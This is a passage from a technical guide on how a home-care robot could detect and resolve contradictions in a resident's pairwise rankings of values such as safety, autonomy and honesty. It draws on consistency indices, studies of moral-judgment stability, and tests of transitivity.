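None of these tie-breakers suits the resident's three tied values. When safety conflicts only with autonomy, she has already said which she ranks higher, and a coin toss would ignore her answer. The equal win counts are a problem only when the robot must choose among three actions, one each for safety, autonomy and honesty. Even then, it should first check whether she stands by all three answers.

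## Finding contradictions within one set of answers

Before the robot goes back to the resident, it has to find out which of her answers conflict and how badly. It has one answer for each of the ten pairs, so for now it can only compare her answers with one another.

### Checking the values three at a time

Five values form ten groups of three, or triples (5 × 4 × 3 / 6). A triple is consistent if one value beats the other two and another loses to both, and it is a cycle if each value wins once. Fairness loses to every other value, and privacy loses to all but fairness, so every triple that includes either of them has a value that loses twice and is therefore consistent. The only remaining triple is safety, autonomy and honesty, which is a cycle.

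If the robot has a forced answer for every pair of values, it only needs to look for cycles of three. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that every longer cycle contains one in this case. Suppose someone puts privacy above fairness, fairness above safety, safety above autonomy, and autonomy above privacy. They must also have chosen between privacy and safety. If they chose privacy, then privacy, safety and autonomy form a cycle. If they chose safety, then privacy, fairness and safety form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to three values.

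The argument fails if some answers are missing. If the robot never asked the person to choose between privacy and safety or between fairness and autonomy, the four answers still contradict each other, but checking three values at a time won't reveal it because every group of three is missing a comparison. The robot then has to follow longer chains of answers.

If the person may say "I can't choose", two more patterns can be contradictions:

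- She puts safety above autonomy and autonomy above privacy, but cannot choose between safety and privacy.
- She cannot choose between safety and autonomy, or between autonomy and privacy, but puts safety above privacy.

Ties add ways for a triple to be inconsistent, so they raise the maximum number of inconsistent triples. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) reports that the maximum for four items is two without ties and four with them. But the second pattern is a contradiction only if "I can't choose" means indifference. Someone who is torn can sensibly give those answers, and the small-improvement test relies on this.

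### Counting the cycles

The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, proposed counting cyclic triples as a measure of inconsistency. When every answer is a forced choice, the robot can do this from the win counts alone. Each consistent triple has exactly one value that beats the other two, and a value with s wins is that value in s(s − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up gives the number of consistent triples, a result that *Extension of Hyperspace Selections* (2023) states as a theorem. The remaining triples are cycles. For n values, their number d simplifies to:

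d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ × (sum of the squared win counts)

The resident's win counts are 3, 3, 3, 1 and 0. The first term is 5 × 4 × 9 / 12 = 15, and half the sum of the squares is (9 + 9 + 9 + 1 + 0)/2 = 14, so d = 1.

Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency compares d with the largest number of cycles possible. It is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. For an odd number of values, the formula is:

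consistency = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n)

When the number of values, n, is even, n³ − 4n replaces n³ − n in the formula. Five values can produce at most five cycles, and the resident's answers contain one, so the resident's coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because even random answers score above zero on average. If someone tosses a coin for every answer, each triple has a one in four chance of being a cycle, so five values produce an average of 2.5 cycles and a coefficient of 0.5. The average coefficient for coin tosses is 0.75 with three values and 0.25 with ten, so the robot should not compare coefficients from lists of different lengths. For a long list, the robot can ask about a random selection of pairs. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of cycles among triples whose three pairs were all asked is then an unbiased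 estimate of the share among all triples. This would not work if the robot used a sorting algorithm, because the algorithm chooses pairs based on earlier answers.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Suppose someone ranks the values S, A, H, P, F but gets one answer wrong. A mistake between neighbours, such as safety and autonomy, creates no cycle and only changes the ranking. A mistake between safety and fairness, which are at opposite ends, creates three cycles and lowers the coefficient to 0.4. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith justified counting triples only by simplicity and convenience.

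The position of a cycle in the ranking also matters. If the resident had a clear first and second choice and a cycle among the bottom three values, the coefficient would still be 0.8, but a robot could act on most of her ranking. With her actual cycle, the robot can't tell which value she ranks first. The robot should therefore report which values are in the cycle along with the coefficient.

### How little five values can prove

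There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten forced questions. Of these, 120 contain no cycle (one for each possible order of the values), and another 120 contain exactly one cycle. Someone answering at random therefore has a 12 per cent chance of appearing perfectly consistent and a 23 per cent chance of appearing at least as consistent as the resident.

By the usual 5 per cent standard, then, even ten perfectly consistent answers could not rule out coin tossing. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, gives the cut-offs for longer lists:

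| Values | Average number of cycles from random answers | Most cycles that random answers would stay within only about 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | None: even zero cycles is too likely |
| 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 8.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 | 21 | 13 |

Iida prefers a 10 per cent standard because human decisions are ambiguous. Under that standard, his table allows one cycle for five items. This looks like a mistake, because the probability he quotes, 11.7 per cent, is the chance of no cycles, and the chance of at most one is twice that.

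A sixth value would make the test much more informative, but it would be odd to add a value just for that purpose. The robot can learn more by repeating some of the comparisons.

Even a clear result can be read in two ways. Researchers who run sensory tests assume that the items have an order and use the count to judge the observer. Iida uses the same count to decide whether the items have an order, assuming that the judge is capable. Neither assumption is safe for a resident and her values, because she may have been tired or may have no single order.

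### Contradictions in strength

A person's answers can rank the values consistently and still conflict about how much more one value matters than another. The robot can detect this only if it asks how large these differences are. *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) describes the method behind the analytic hierarchy process, a widely used procedure for decisions with several criteria. For each pair of items, people say how many times as important one is as the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (absolutely more important). The method turns these ratios into weights.

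Suppose another resident says that safety is 3 times as important as autonomy, autonomy is 2 times as important as honesty, and safety is 2 times as important as honesty. Her answers rank safety first, autonomy second and honesty third, with no cycle. But her first two answers imply that safety is 3 × 2 = 6 times as important as honesty, and she said 2.

In the table below, each entry is the importance of the row's value divided by that of the column's value.

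| | Safety | Autonomy | Honesty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Autonomy | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Honesty | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.19 |

A short way to find Saaty's weights for three values is to multiply the entries in each row (giving 6, 2/3 and 1/4), take the cube roots (1.82, 0.87 and 0.63) and scale them to add up to 1.

To measure the inconsistency, multiply each entry in the safety row by the weight of its column and add the results: 0.547 + 3 × 0.263 + 2 × 0.190 = 1.716. This is about 3.136 times safety's own weight, and the other two rows give the same multiple. Mathematicians call it the principal eigenvalue. If answers about n values are perfectly consistent, it equals n, and any inconsistency makes it larger. Saaty's consistency index is the excess divided by n − 1:

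(3.136 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.068

The consistency ratio divides this by the average index of randomly generated answers, which is 0.58 for three items:

0.068/0.58 = 0.12

Saaty's customary limit is 0.1, which means accepting answers with less than 10 per cent of the inconsistency of random ones (Brunelli, 2015, *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*). This resident's answers fail the test, although her order is transitive.

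The conflict could affect what the robot does. Safety is 2.9 times as important as honesty according to the weights, but she said it was twice as important. Suppose that, on a common scale from 0 to 10, a lie would gain 4 in safety and lose 10 in honesty. The robot should tell the truth if it follows her direct answer, because 2 × 4 = 8 is less than 10, but it should lie if it uses the weights, because 2.9 × 4 = 11.6 is more than 10.

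But "3 times as important" probably doesn't mean anything definite to her, since nobody has defined a unit of either value. If she pictures a broken hip in one question and a bruise in the next, her answers can conflict even though her priorities haven't changed.

### Why the 0.1 limit is a weak test

Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, point out that Saaty's limit of 0.1 for the index had no theoretical basis. He later applied the same figure to the ratio, but they consider it unclear whether 0.1 means the same degree of consistency for three items as for nine. *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that some users apply a stricter limit of 0.05 to three or four items, and it calls such limits arbitrary. The random average is also somewhat arbitrary because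 it depends on the largest number on the scale, as *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) notes.

With three values, a small change in one answer can determine whether a person passes the test. If the second resident had said that safety was three times as important as honesty instead of twice as important, her ratio would have dropped from 0.12 to just under 0.05, and she would have passed even the stricter test.

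The scale can also cause a failure. On Saaty's scale, "strongly more" counts as 5. To be consistent, someone who strongly prefers safety to autonomy, and autonomy to honesty, would have to say that safety is 25 times as important as honesty, but the scale stops at 9. Even answering 9 gives a ratio of 0.101, so this person fails the test whichever number they choose.

The more serious problem for a robot is that answers containing a cycle can pass Saaty's test. Suppose the first resident gave her ten answers as ratios, rating safety twice as important as autonomy, autonomy twice as important as honesty, and honesty twice as important as safety. She also rated each of these three twice as important as privacy and four times as important as fairness, and privacy twice as important as fairness. The principal eigenvalue would then be 5.31 and the consistency index 0.078. With a random average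 of 1.12 for five items, the consistency ratio would be 0.07. Her answers, which have no top value, would therefore pass the test that the second resident's clearly ordered answers fail.

Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden (2002) showed in *Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method* that answers can pass the consistency test and still be contradictory. *On Axiomatization of Inconsistency Indicators for Pairwise Comparisons* (2013) argues that, with enough items, Saaty's limits can miss even large errors. It also quotes a simulation study in which fewer sets of answers passed as the number of items grew, but those that passed contained more contradictory judgements.

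Obata and Shiraishi favour an index that scores each triple separately. It divides the ratio implied by two of the answers by the ratio that the person gave directly. If the result is x, the triple scores x + 1/x − 2, which is 0 when the answers agree. The second resident scores 3 + 1/3 − 2 = 1.3. The first resident's cycle is a worse contradiction and scores higher, at 6.1, because two of her answers make safety 4 times as important as honesty, while the third makes it half as important (x = 8).

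But the index averages the scores over all the triples. Six of her other triples score 0.5 because, for example, she makes safety twice as important as autonomy but both twice as important as privacy. The remaining three score 0, so her average is only 0.9, and she again looks more consistent than the second resident. The robot should therefore look at each triple separately. Obata and Shiraishi also suggest leaving out one item at a time to locate the inconsistency. If the robot leaves out safety, autonomy or honesty, the first resident's average falls to 0.25, but if it leaves out privacy or fairness, the average rises to 1.9.

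A home-care robot should count cycles first, because a cycle affects which value the robot acts on. Conflicting preference strengths matter when the robot uses weights. In that case, checking whether the conflict would change an action is more useful than checking whether the consistency ratio exceeds 0.1.

### Comparing a person with simulated random respondents

The random averages above apply only when the robot asks about every pair. If it uses a sorting algorithm, skips some pairs or accepts "I can't choose" as an answer, it needs a different baseline, which it can get by simulating people who answer the questions it asked at random.

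Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, used this approach in a survey of 3,510 academics in the United States. Each respondent listed journals and conferences they would like to publish in, then made an average of 46 comparisons between pairs of them. The survey first paired the journals and conferences at random, then paired winners with winners and losers with losers. The researchers used a program called SpringRank to infer each person's ranking from their choices.

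Respondents contradicted their inferred rankings in only 3.3 per cent of choices, and 55.7 per cent of respondents never did. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because the program fits each ranking to the same choices it is then checked against. Even random answers will partly match a ranking fitted to them, especially if each item appears in only a few comparisons.

Van Buskirk and colleagues therefore simulated respondents who chose at random, to find out whether contradictions were concentrated in a particular part of the ranking. The simulation kept the real respondents' items, number of comparisons, pairing method and tendency to express indifference. On a scale from 0 for a person's least preferred item to 1 for the most preferred, the higher-ranked item in a contradictory pair averaged 0.51 among real respondents and 0.6 in the simulation. Real people's contradictions thus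 tended to involve items they liked less, and the pairing method did not explain this. Van Buskirk and colleagues do not report how many contradictions the simulated respondents produced, so the 3.3 per cent cannot be compared with a random baseline.

A robot could use the same method to get that missing number:

1. Run the questioning program with a simulated person who picks at random and says "I can't choose" as often as the resident did.
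2. If the program chooses each question from earlier answers, let it respond to the random answers in the same way.
3. Calculate the same measure of inconsistency as for the resident.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find how often random answers did at least as well as hers.

When the robot finds the ranking with a sort, every simulated person comes out perfectly consistent, so the robot can't conclude anything from the resident's consistency. If it adds two check questions whose answers the ranking already implies, someone answering at random has a one in four chance of passing both. With ten values and eight checks, the chance is one in 256.

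A person can easily beat the coin-tossing baseline and still be careless, for example by always picking the first option. The robot can simulate this habit too. If the options follow the balanced order suggested earlier, in which every value comes first twice, each value wins twice. That produces five cycles, the maximum, and a coefficient of 0. But if the designer always puts the options in the order safety, autonomy, honesty, privacy, fairness, the same habit produces a perfectly consistent ranking. The robot should therefore record which option came first each time. You can't tell from a table like the resident's, which names the winning value first in every row, whether she was just choosing the first option.

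### What consistent answers can hide

Someone can also give consistent answers without consulting their values. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that picks a ranking at random and answers every question accordingly. Its answers never form a cycle, but it gives a different ranking the next time. Another method can produce the same cycles in its comparisons every time and still always arrive at the same final ranking.

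They found a similar difference in practice between consistency within one run and consistency across runs when three language models compared people in need of housing support or emergency care. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most alike from one run to the next. A person who answers a set of questions once without producing a cycle might likewise give a different ranking the next time.

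Consistency also doesn't show that the ranking is right. Saaty regarded it as necessary but not sufficient, and warned that improving it does not bring the answer closer to real life. The second resident could make her three answers agree by changing her last ratio from 2 to 6, but 2 may have been the only answer she had thought about carefully. *On Estimation of Priority Vectors Derived from Inconsistent Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (Kazibudzki, 2022) calls the supposed link between consistent judgements and accurate weights a "purely heuristic assumption".

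A consistent misunderstanding is the hardest fault to detect. Suppose a resident believes that the corridor sensor films her, when it records only who gets up. She might reject every use of it, put privacy above all four other values and answer the remaining questions consistently. Her coefficient would be 1, even though privacy might not belong at the top of her ranking. Her answers to further dilemmas about the sensor would rest on the same mistake, so the robot would have to ask her what she thinks the sensor records.

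## Telling unstable answers from a settled contradiction

The resident's cycle of safety, autonomy and honesty may be a settled contradiction she would repeat whenever the robot asked, or it may come from one answer she would not give again tomorrow. The robot has asked about each pair only once, so it has to ask again to tell which. It also needs to know how often people change their answers to moral questions when nothing relevant has changed.

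### How often people change their answers

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. People could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the choices appeared in every session. To make these harder to recognise, the researchers randomly swapped the patients between left and right and changed the order of their features. They measured *stability*, the share of times a person gives their most frequent answer to a repeated choice. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80 per cent.

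The researchers ran two studies and analysed only the people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. The second study described the patients in more detail and included each repeated choice twice per session. Three of these repeated choices were meant to be easy, and three were meant to divide people.

| Repeated choice (second study) | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
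|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six, and individual stability on the controversial choices ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. The range of 10 to 18 per cent quoted earlier is from the paper's abstract, but the average rates of departure for single controversial choices run from about 5 per cent in the first study to 14 per cent in the second.

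Haste does not seem to explain the unstable answers. On the controversial choices, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average) than over answers that matched it (9.1 to 10.0 seconds). Accidental clicks probably explain little either, since people had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Having many differences between the patients was not enough to make answers unstable, since one uncontroversial pair differed in all five features, like the controversial pairs, and still had a stability of 99 per cent.

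Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much priority that person gave each patient. On the controversial choices, answers tended to be less stable when the two patients' priorities were closer (the correlation between stability and the gap in priority was 0.43). The estimation method produces part of this correlation, because the estimates drew partly on the repeated answers, and inconsistent answers to a choice would have brought the two estimates closer together.

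The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs. Not all of the disagreement came from people changing how they decided, because when the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the session models still agreed on only 88 to 89 per cent of pairs. Models of different people agreed almost as often as models of the same person, on 73 to 75 per cent of pairs. But each of those models used all of one person's sessions, and the extra data may have raised their agreement.

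The participants were mostly Americans with nothing at stake, so the answers of older people asked about their own homes could be more or less stable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) used a similar design on a larger scale. It analysed the 404 of its 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. It also repeated choices within and between sessions, which is useful because an answer that changes within a session is more likely to be noise, while one that changes between sessions could reflect a new opinion.

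### Whether people have reasons for changing

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. People answered on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), then judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with new names for the characters. Between 8 and 20 per cent of people crossed the midpoint on each dilemma, averaging 14 per cent. The average crossing covered 3.56 points, which is more than a small shift around the middle. Just over half of the participants crossed the midpoint on at least one dilemma.

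A person who has found a good reason to change their mind should usually stick to the new view. To check whether changed verdicts lasted, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked for a third round of judgements and analysed 241 people. Those who had changed their verdict on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of changing it in the third. People who reported changing their mind after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. The true share may be higher, because people can forget their reasons or fail to notice them, but the lack of persistence suggests that most of these changes were not carefully considered.

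### What a stability of 86 per cent implies

Suppose a resident's stability on a close call is 0.86, about the average for the controversial kidney choices, and her answers are independent. If the robot asks her the same question twice, her answers will differ 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24 per cent of the time. (The 14 per cent in the sacrificial dilemmas is how often two answers to the same question differ, so it corresponds to a higher stability of about 0.92.) If the robot asks three times and takes the majority, it gets her usual answer 0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 95 per cent of the time. If it asks five times, this rises to 98 per cent.

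Now suppose that she ranks safety above autonomy and autonomy above honesty, with no contradiction at all, but all three comparisons are close calls. Her answers can form a cycle in two ways:

- She gives her usual answers about safety–autonomy and autonomy–honesty but departs from it on safety–honesty: 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.14.
- She departs from her usual answers on the first two pairs but not on safety–honesty: 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.86.

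Together these come to 0.86 × 0.14, or 12 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random answers. So a single cycle is weak evidence against an underlying order. If all ten pairs of five values were close calls, a person with a consistent order would produce 1.2 cycles on average, more than the one the resident produced.

This may overstate the effect of noise, because safety and honesty are two places apart in that ranking and should be easier to compare than adjacent values. If her stability on that pair were 0.99, the chance of a cycle would fall to about 3 per cent.

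With a stability of 0.86, someone whose priorities really are circular would show a cycle 64 per cent of the time. The other 36 per cent of the time, noise would hide the cycle and the three answers would fit an order. A cycle is about five times as likely from such a person as from someone with an order and three close calls. But if only one person in ten had a settled cycle and the other nine had such an order, 63 per cent of the cycles the robot saw would still come from noise. Nobody knows the real proportion. *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues similarly that errors in people's moral intuitions would produce about as many cycles as we observe, so the cycles are little evidence that moral truth is circular.

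A few questions are not enough for the robot to replace the 0.86 with the resident's own figure. Stability is the share of answers that match the person's more common answer, so even someone tossing a coin would average 75 per cent over three askings. Someone whose true stability was 0.86 would average 88 per cent, which is too close to tell the two apart.

### Testing for an order behind changing answers

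If answers vary, the robot needs a definition of transitivity that allows for this. *CurmElo*, which describes a way of ranking things through forced choices, treats someone as preferring X to Y if they choose X at least half the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* applies the usual requirement to preferences in this sense:

If P(X over Y) ≥ ½ and P(Y over Z) ≥ ½, then P(X over Z) ≥ ½.

If X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, moderate stochastic transitivity requires the probability that X beats Z to be at least the smaller of those two probabilities, and strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong version, so it cannot reproduce a cycle.

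To test the weak version, the robot asks about each pair several times and checks whether the majority choices form an order. Suppose a resident chooses safety over autonomy four times out of five, autonomy over honesty four times out of five, and safety over honesty three times out of five. Her majority choices rank safety first, autonomy second and honesty third, even though some of her answers changed. If she chose safety over honesty only twice, her majority choices would form a cycle, but the robot could not conclude that she had violated the requirement, because someone who chooses safety over honesty 60 per cent of the time has a 32 per cent chance of choosing honesty at least three times out of five.

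Researchers have sometimes skipped this step. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) criticised the brain-imaging study *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* for classifying people by a numerical index of intransitivity without a model of variable choice. Regenwetter and Dana found that the data from many studies designed to produce intransitive choices were consistent with transitive preferences. Economists still disagree about how many cycles remain after a proper test.

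*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), the most relevant human evidence on moral choices, tested whether 28 people's moral preferences were transitive. Everyone's answers were consistent with a single order plus noise, as weak stochastic transitivity requires. A version of this model that allowed only a little noise performed poorly. These results support treating the resident's cycle as noise until there is better evidence, though 28 people are too few to show that settled cycles are rare.

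Their answers also fitted another explanation, in which a person's ranking is transitive at any one moment but varies over time. Such a person can produce a cycle without ever holding contradictory views at the same time. Suppose her ranking is safety, autonomy, honesty on a third of days; autonomy, honesty, safety on another third; and honesty, safety, autonomy on the rest. On two days out of three she puts safety above autonomy, and the same is true of autonomy above honesty and honesty above safety. If the robot asks about one pair a day, it may record a cycle even though her ranking contains none on any single day. It should therefore ask about all three pairs in one sitting and store the date with each answer.

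### The same test on language models

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, applied these tests to five language models released in 2025. The results show how the way we combine answers can create or hide a ranking. They do not show how a resident ranks her values, because the subjects were not people.

Each question asked which of two wrongs was morally worse, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows or a man forbidding his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. The wrongs violated seven principles, including physical care, liberty and loyalty, which gave 21 pairs. The researchers took the wrongs from an existing collection, grouped them into six sets by severity and presented each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of answers across the five models. They could read off the probability that a model would answer "1" or "2", so they did not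 need to repeat any question. The models answered with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets. Only 8 passed a stricter test, which required a model to favour the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, violating physical care moved from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

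When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of the four, that ranking matched none of the model's individual sets. A robot that averages a resident's answers across stories could likewise give her a ranking she does not hold in any of them.

Averaging can also create a cycle. The following example uses numbers from the paper, with our three values in place of its letters:

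| Stories | S over A | A over H | S over H | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set in the kitchen | 90% | 60% | 90% | S, A, H |
| Set in the garden | 20% | 90% | 0% | A, H, S |
| Average | 55% | 75% | 45% | Cycle |

This person ranks the values in one clear order in the kitchen and in a different clear order in the garden. Averaging the answers from the two settings produces the same cycle as the resident's answers, with safety above autonomy, autonomy above honesty and honesty above safety, but neither setting has this cycle on its own. The robot should therefore check whether the answers depend on the setting before it combines them.

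### When there may be no view to find

Some answers vary because the person has no opinion on the question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied people who rate chatbot replies, often to help train the chatbots. They found 44 cases in which the same person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four categories.

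| Category | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no real preference | 25 | A chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference: formed on the spot | 14 | A chatbot avoids saying whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact: a fault in the rating process | 4 | A chatbot only repeats the question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot agrees with a user's criticism of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

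The categories are useful because the robot should respond differently to each. If someone has no view, the robot should not infer a priority. If she forms a view on the spot, her answer may depend on which consideration she noticed first, such as whether the chatbot seemed balanced or evasive.

The counts are a poor guide to what a resident's changed answer means. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only inconsistent ratings, so we can't tell from the counts how often people lack a view. They also sorted the cases largely by what the exchange was about, and counted a rating as a non-attitude if they saw no plausible basis for a preference. A dilemma about honesty and safety always gives people such a basis, so by this standard almost none of the resident's answers would be non-attitudes, even if she had never thought about the question. And the person who rated "Hello" 10 and then 100 may have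 been careless.

Repeating a question also won't reveal that people interpret it differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative and another may always take it to mean comforting, and both can be consistent. In a second dataset, they found that demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. A robot therefore probably can't predict which residents will need more repeats.

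### Repeat, vary and wait

To find out why an answer changed, the robot can ask about the same pair in four ways:

1. **Repeat the dilemma.** Later in the same session, after some other questions, it presents the same dilemma with the options reversed.
2. **Vary the story.** It asks about the same two values in at least two new dilemmas with similar stakes.
3. **Wait.** After a week or more, it presents the original dilemma and the new ones again.
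4. **Change the stakes.** If the answers still look random, it makes the possible loss to one value much larger.

The table shows the pattern of answers to expect under each explanation. Noise can disrupt any of these patterns, so "same" means the same answer most of the time.

| Explanation | Original dilemma repeated | New stories | After a week or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise around a stable priority | Same | Same | Same |
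| Dependence on context | Same | Different in some stories | The same differences again |
| A change of mind | Same | Same | Different, and the new answer lasts |
| No view | Either | Either | Either |

The last step is necessary because someone who finds a choice close can look like someone who has no view. A person for whom honesty and safety are almost equally important should choose safety more often as the possible injury gets worse. A person who has no view, or is not paying attention, may keep answering either way.

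To identify a change of mind, the robot needs several answers from before and after it. If a resident puts honesty first three times one week and safety first three times the next, noise is an unlikely explanation. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has about a 3 per cent chance of switching this cleanly in either direction, and someone with a stable priority and a stability of 0.86 has about a 0.3 per cent chance. The robot should still ask once more before it treats the new view as lasting, since many of the changes in the sacrificial dilemmas did not last.

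Some people change their minds during questioning. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about kidney allocation, two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependants mattered when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Four others wanted more information and said it might change their judgement. The robot should note whether a changed answer followed a question about reasons or a new fact, because the later answer may then be better considered.

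When the robot repeats a question, a resident who remembers her first answer may give it again just to seem consistent, so the robot should change names and minor details. It should do this carefully, because new wording may change her answer. One of Ghafouri's raters gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, but gave 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

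The robot should also keep to one type of question. In six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed that which of two actions seems more moral can depend on how the researcher asks. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports the same kind of reversal. If a resident chooses safety in a dilemma but later rates honesty higher, the difference may come from the type of question. The robot's own remarks can also influence her, so it should use the same neutral script each time.

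### The resident's answer about honesty and safety

The resident put honesty above safety in the frosty-steps dilemma, where she did not want the robot to tell the caretaker that someone had slipped. The robot now presents two new dilemmas about the same values. The first closely resembles the original:

> You are about to have a bath, and the rail beside it is slightly loose. A repairer is free, but she will come straight away only if someone has fallen, and nobody has. If the robot tells her that nobody has fallen, you use the loose rail, with a small chance of a bruise. If it tells her that someone has fallen, she tightens the rail before your bath, and she believes something false.

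The second is the football dilemma, in which the lie would be to her.

She puts safety first both times. If we again assume a stability of 0.86, we can compare how well three explanations predict her answers of honesty, safety and safety:

| Explanation | Chance of these three answers |
|---|---|
| She usually puts safety first, and the first answer was noise | 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 10% |
| She usually puts honesty first, and both new answers were noise | 0.86 × 0.14 × 0.14 = 2% |
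| She puts honesty first on the frosty steps and safety first in the two new stories | 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 64% |

After the new answers, her general priority is about six times as likely to be safety as honesty. The third explanation fits best, but it allows a different priority for each story, so it will always fit well. It is also a little strained here, because the bath rail and the frosty steps are so similar. Some difference between them could still matter to her. For example, she may see the caretaker every day and dislike deceiving him, but not mind a lie to a repairer she has never met.

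Repeating the frosty-steps dilemma would settle this faster than asking about new stories. There is an 86 per cent chance that she will now put safety first if her first answer was noise, and the same chance that she will put honesty first again if the caretaker makes the difference. One repeat therefore changes the odds between these explanations by a factor of six, and a second repeat a week later would make the result much firmer. Until then, the robot should record that she leans towards safety over honesty and that the frosty steps may be an exception.

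The robot also has to repeat the other two comparisons in the cycle. She has answered each of them only once, and the wording of the kitchen dilemma favoured safety over autonomy, so either answer could be the unstable one. If the robot repeated only the comparison between honesty and safety and stopped as soon as the cycle disappeared, it would eventually arrive at a ranking even if she didn't have one.

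## Putting a contradiction right

The robot can remove the resident's cycle by calculating which of her answers to overrule, or it can ask her. Calculation requires no time or patience from her, but it changes her ranking without her knowledge.

### Overruling as few answers as possible

The usual method is to find the ranking that requires reversing the fewest answers. With five values, the robot can check all 120 rankings. Slater, who objected to counting cycles, preferred to measure inconsistency by this minimum number of reversals.

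The method works well on an isolated slip. If someone who ranks the values S, A, H, P, F once puts fairness above safety, reversing that answer is the only single change that removes every cycle. With the first resident's ten answers, the method gets stuck:

| Answer reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| H above S | S, A, H, P, F |
| S above A | A, H, S, P, F |
| A above H | H, S, A, P, F |

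Each of these rankings reverses one answer, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over another. A program that returns only one is probably returning the first it checked.

Repeated answers can break the deadlock if the robot counts every answer that a ranking overrules. Since the bath-rail and football dilemmas, the resident has put safety above honesty twice and honesty above safety once. She has answered the other two comparisons once each. Privacy and fairness stay at the bottom, which leaves six orders for the top three:

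| Top three | Answers overruled | Total |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, H | H above S | 1 |
| S, H, A | H above S, A above H | 2 |
| A, S, H | H above S, S above A | 2 |
| A, H, S | S above A, S above H (twice) | 3 |
| H, S, A | A above H, S above H (twice) | 3 |
| H, A, S | S above A, A above H, S above H (twice) | 4 |

The best ranking is now S, A, H, P, F. To see how firm this is, suppose again that each answer independently has an 86 per cent chance of matching her real order. Each extra answer that contradicts a ranking makes that ranking about six times less likely (0.86/0.14). If the six possible orders of S, A and H were equally likely to begin with, the order S, A, H now has a probability of about 72 per cent. Before the two new answers, it and its two rivals had a probability of 29 per cent each.

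That lead could easily disappear. If the robot asks two more questions about safety and autonomy, worded more fairly than the kitchen dilemma, and she puts autonomy first both times, the best order becomes A, S, H. The robot should ask about the three pairs equally often, because otherwise the pair it asks about most will count most.

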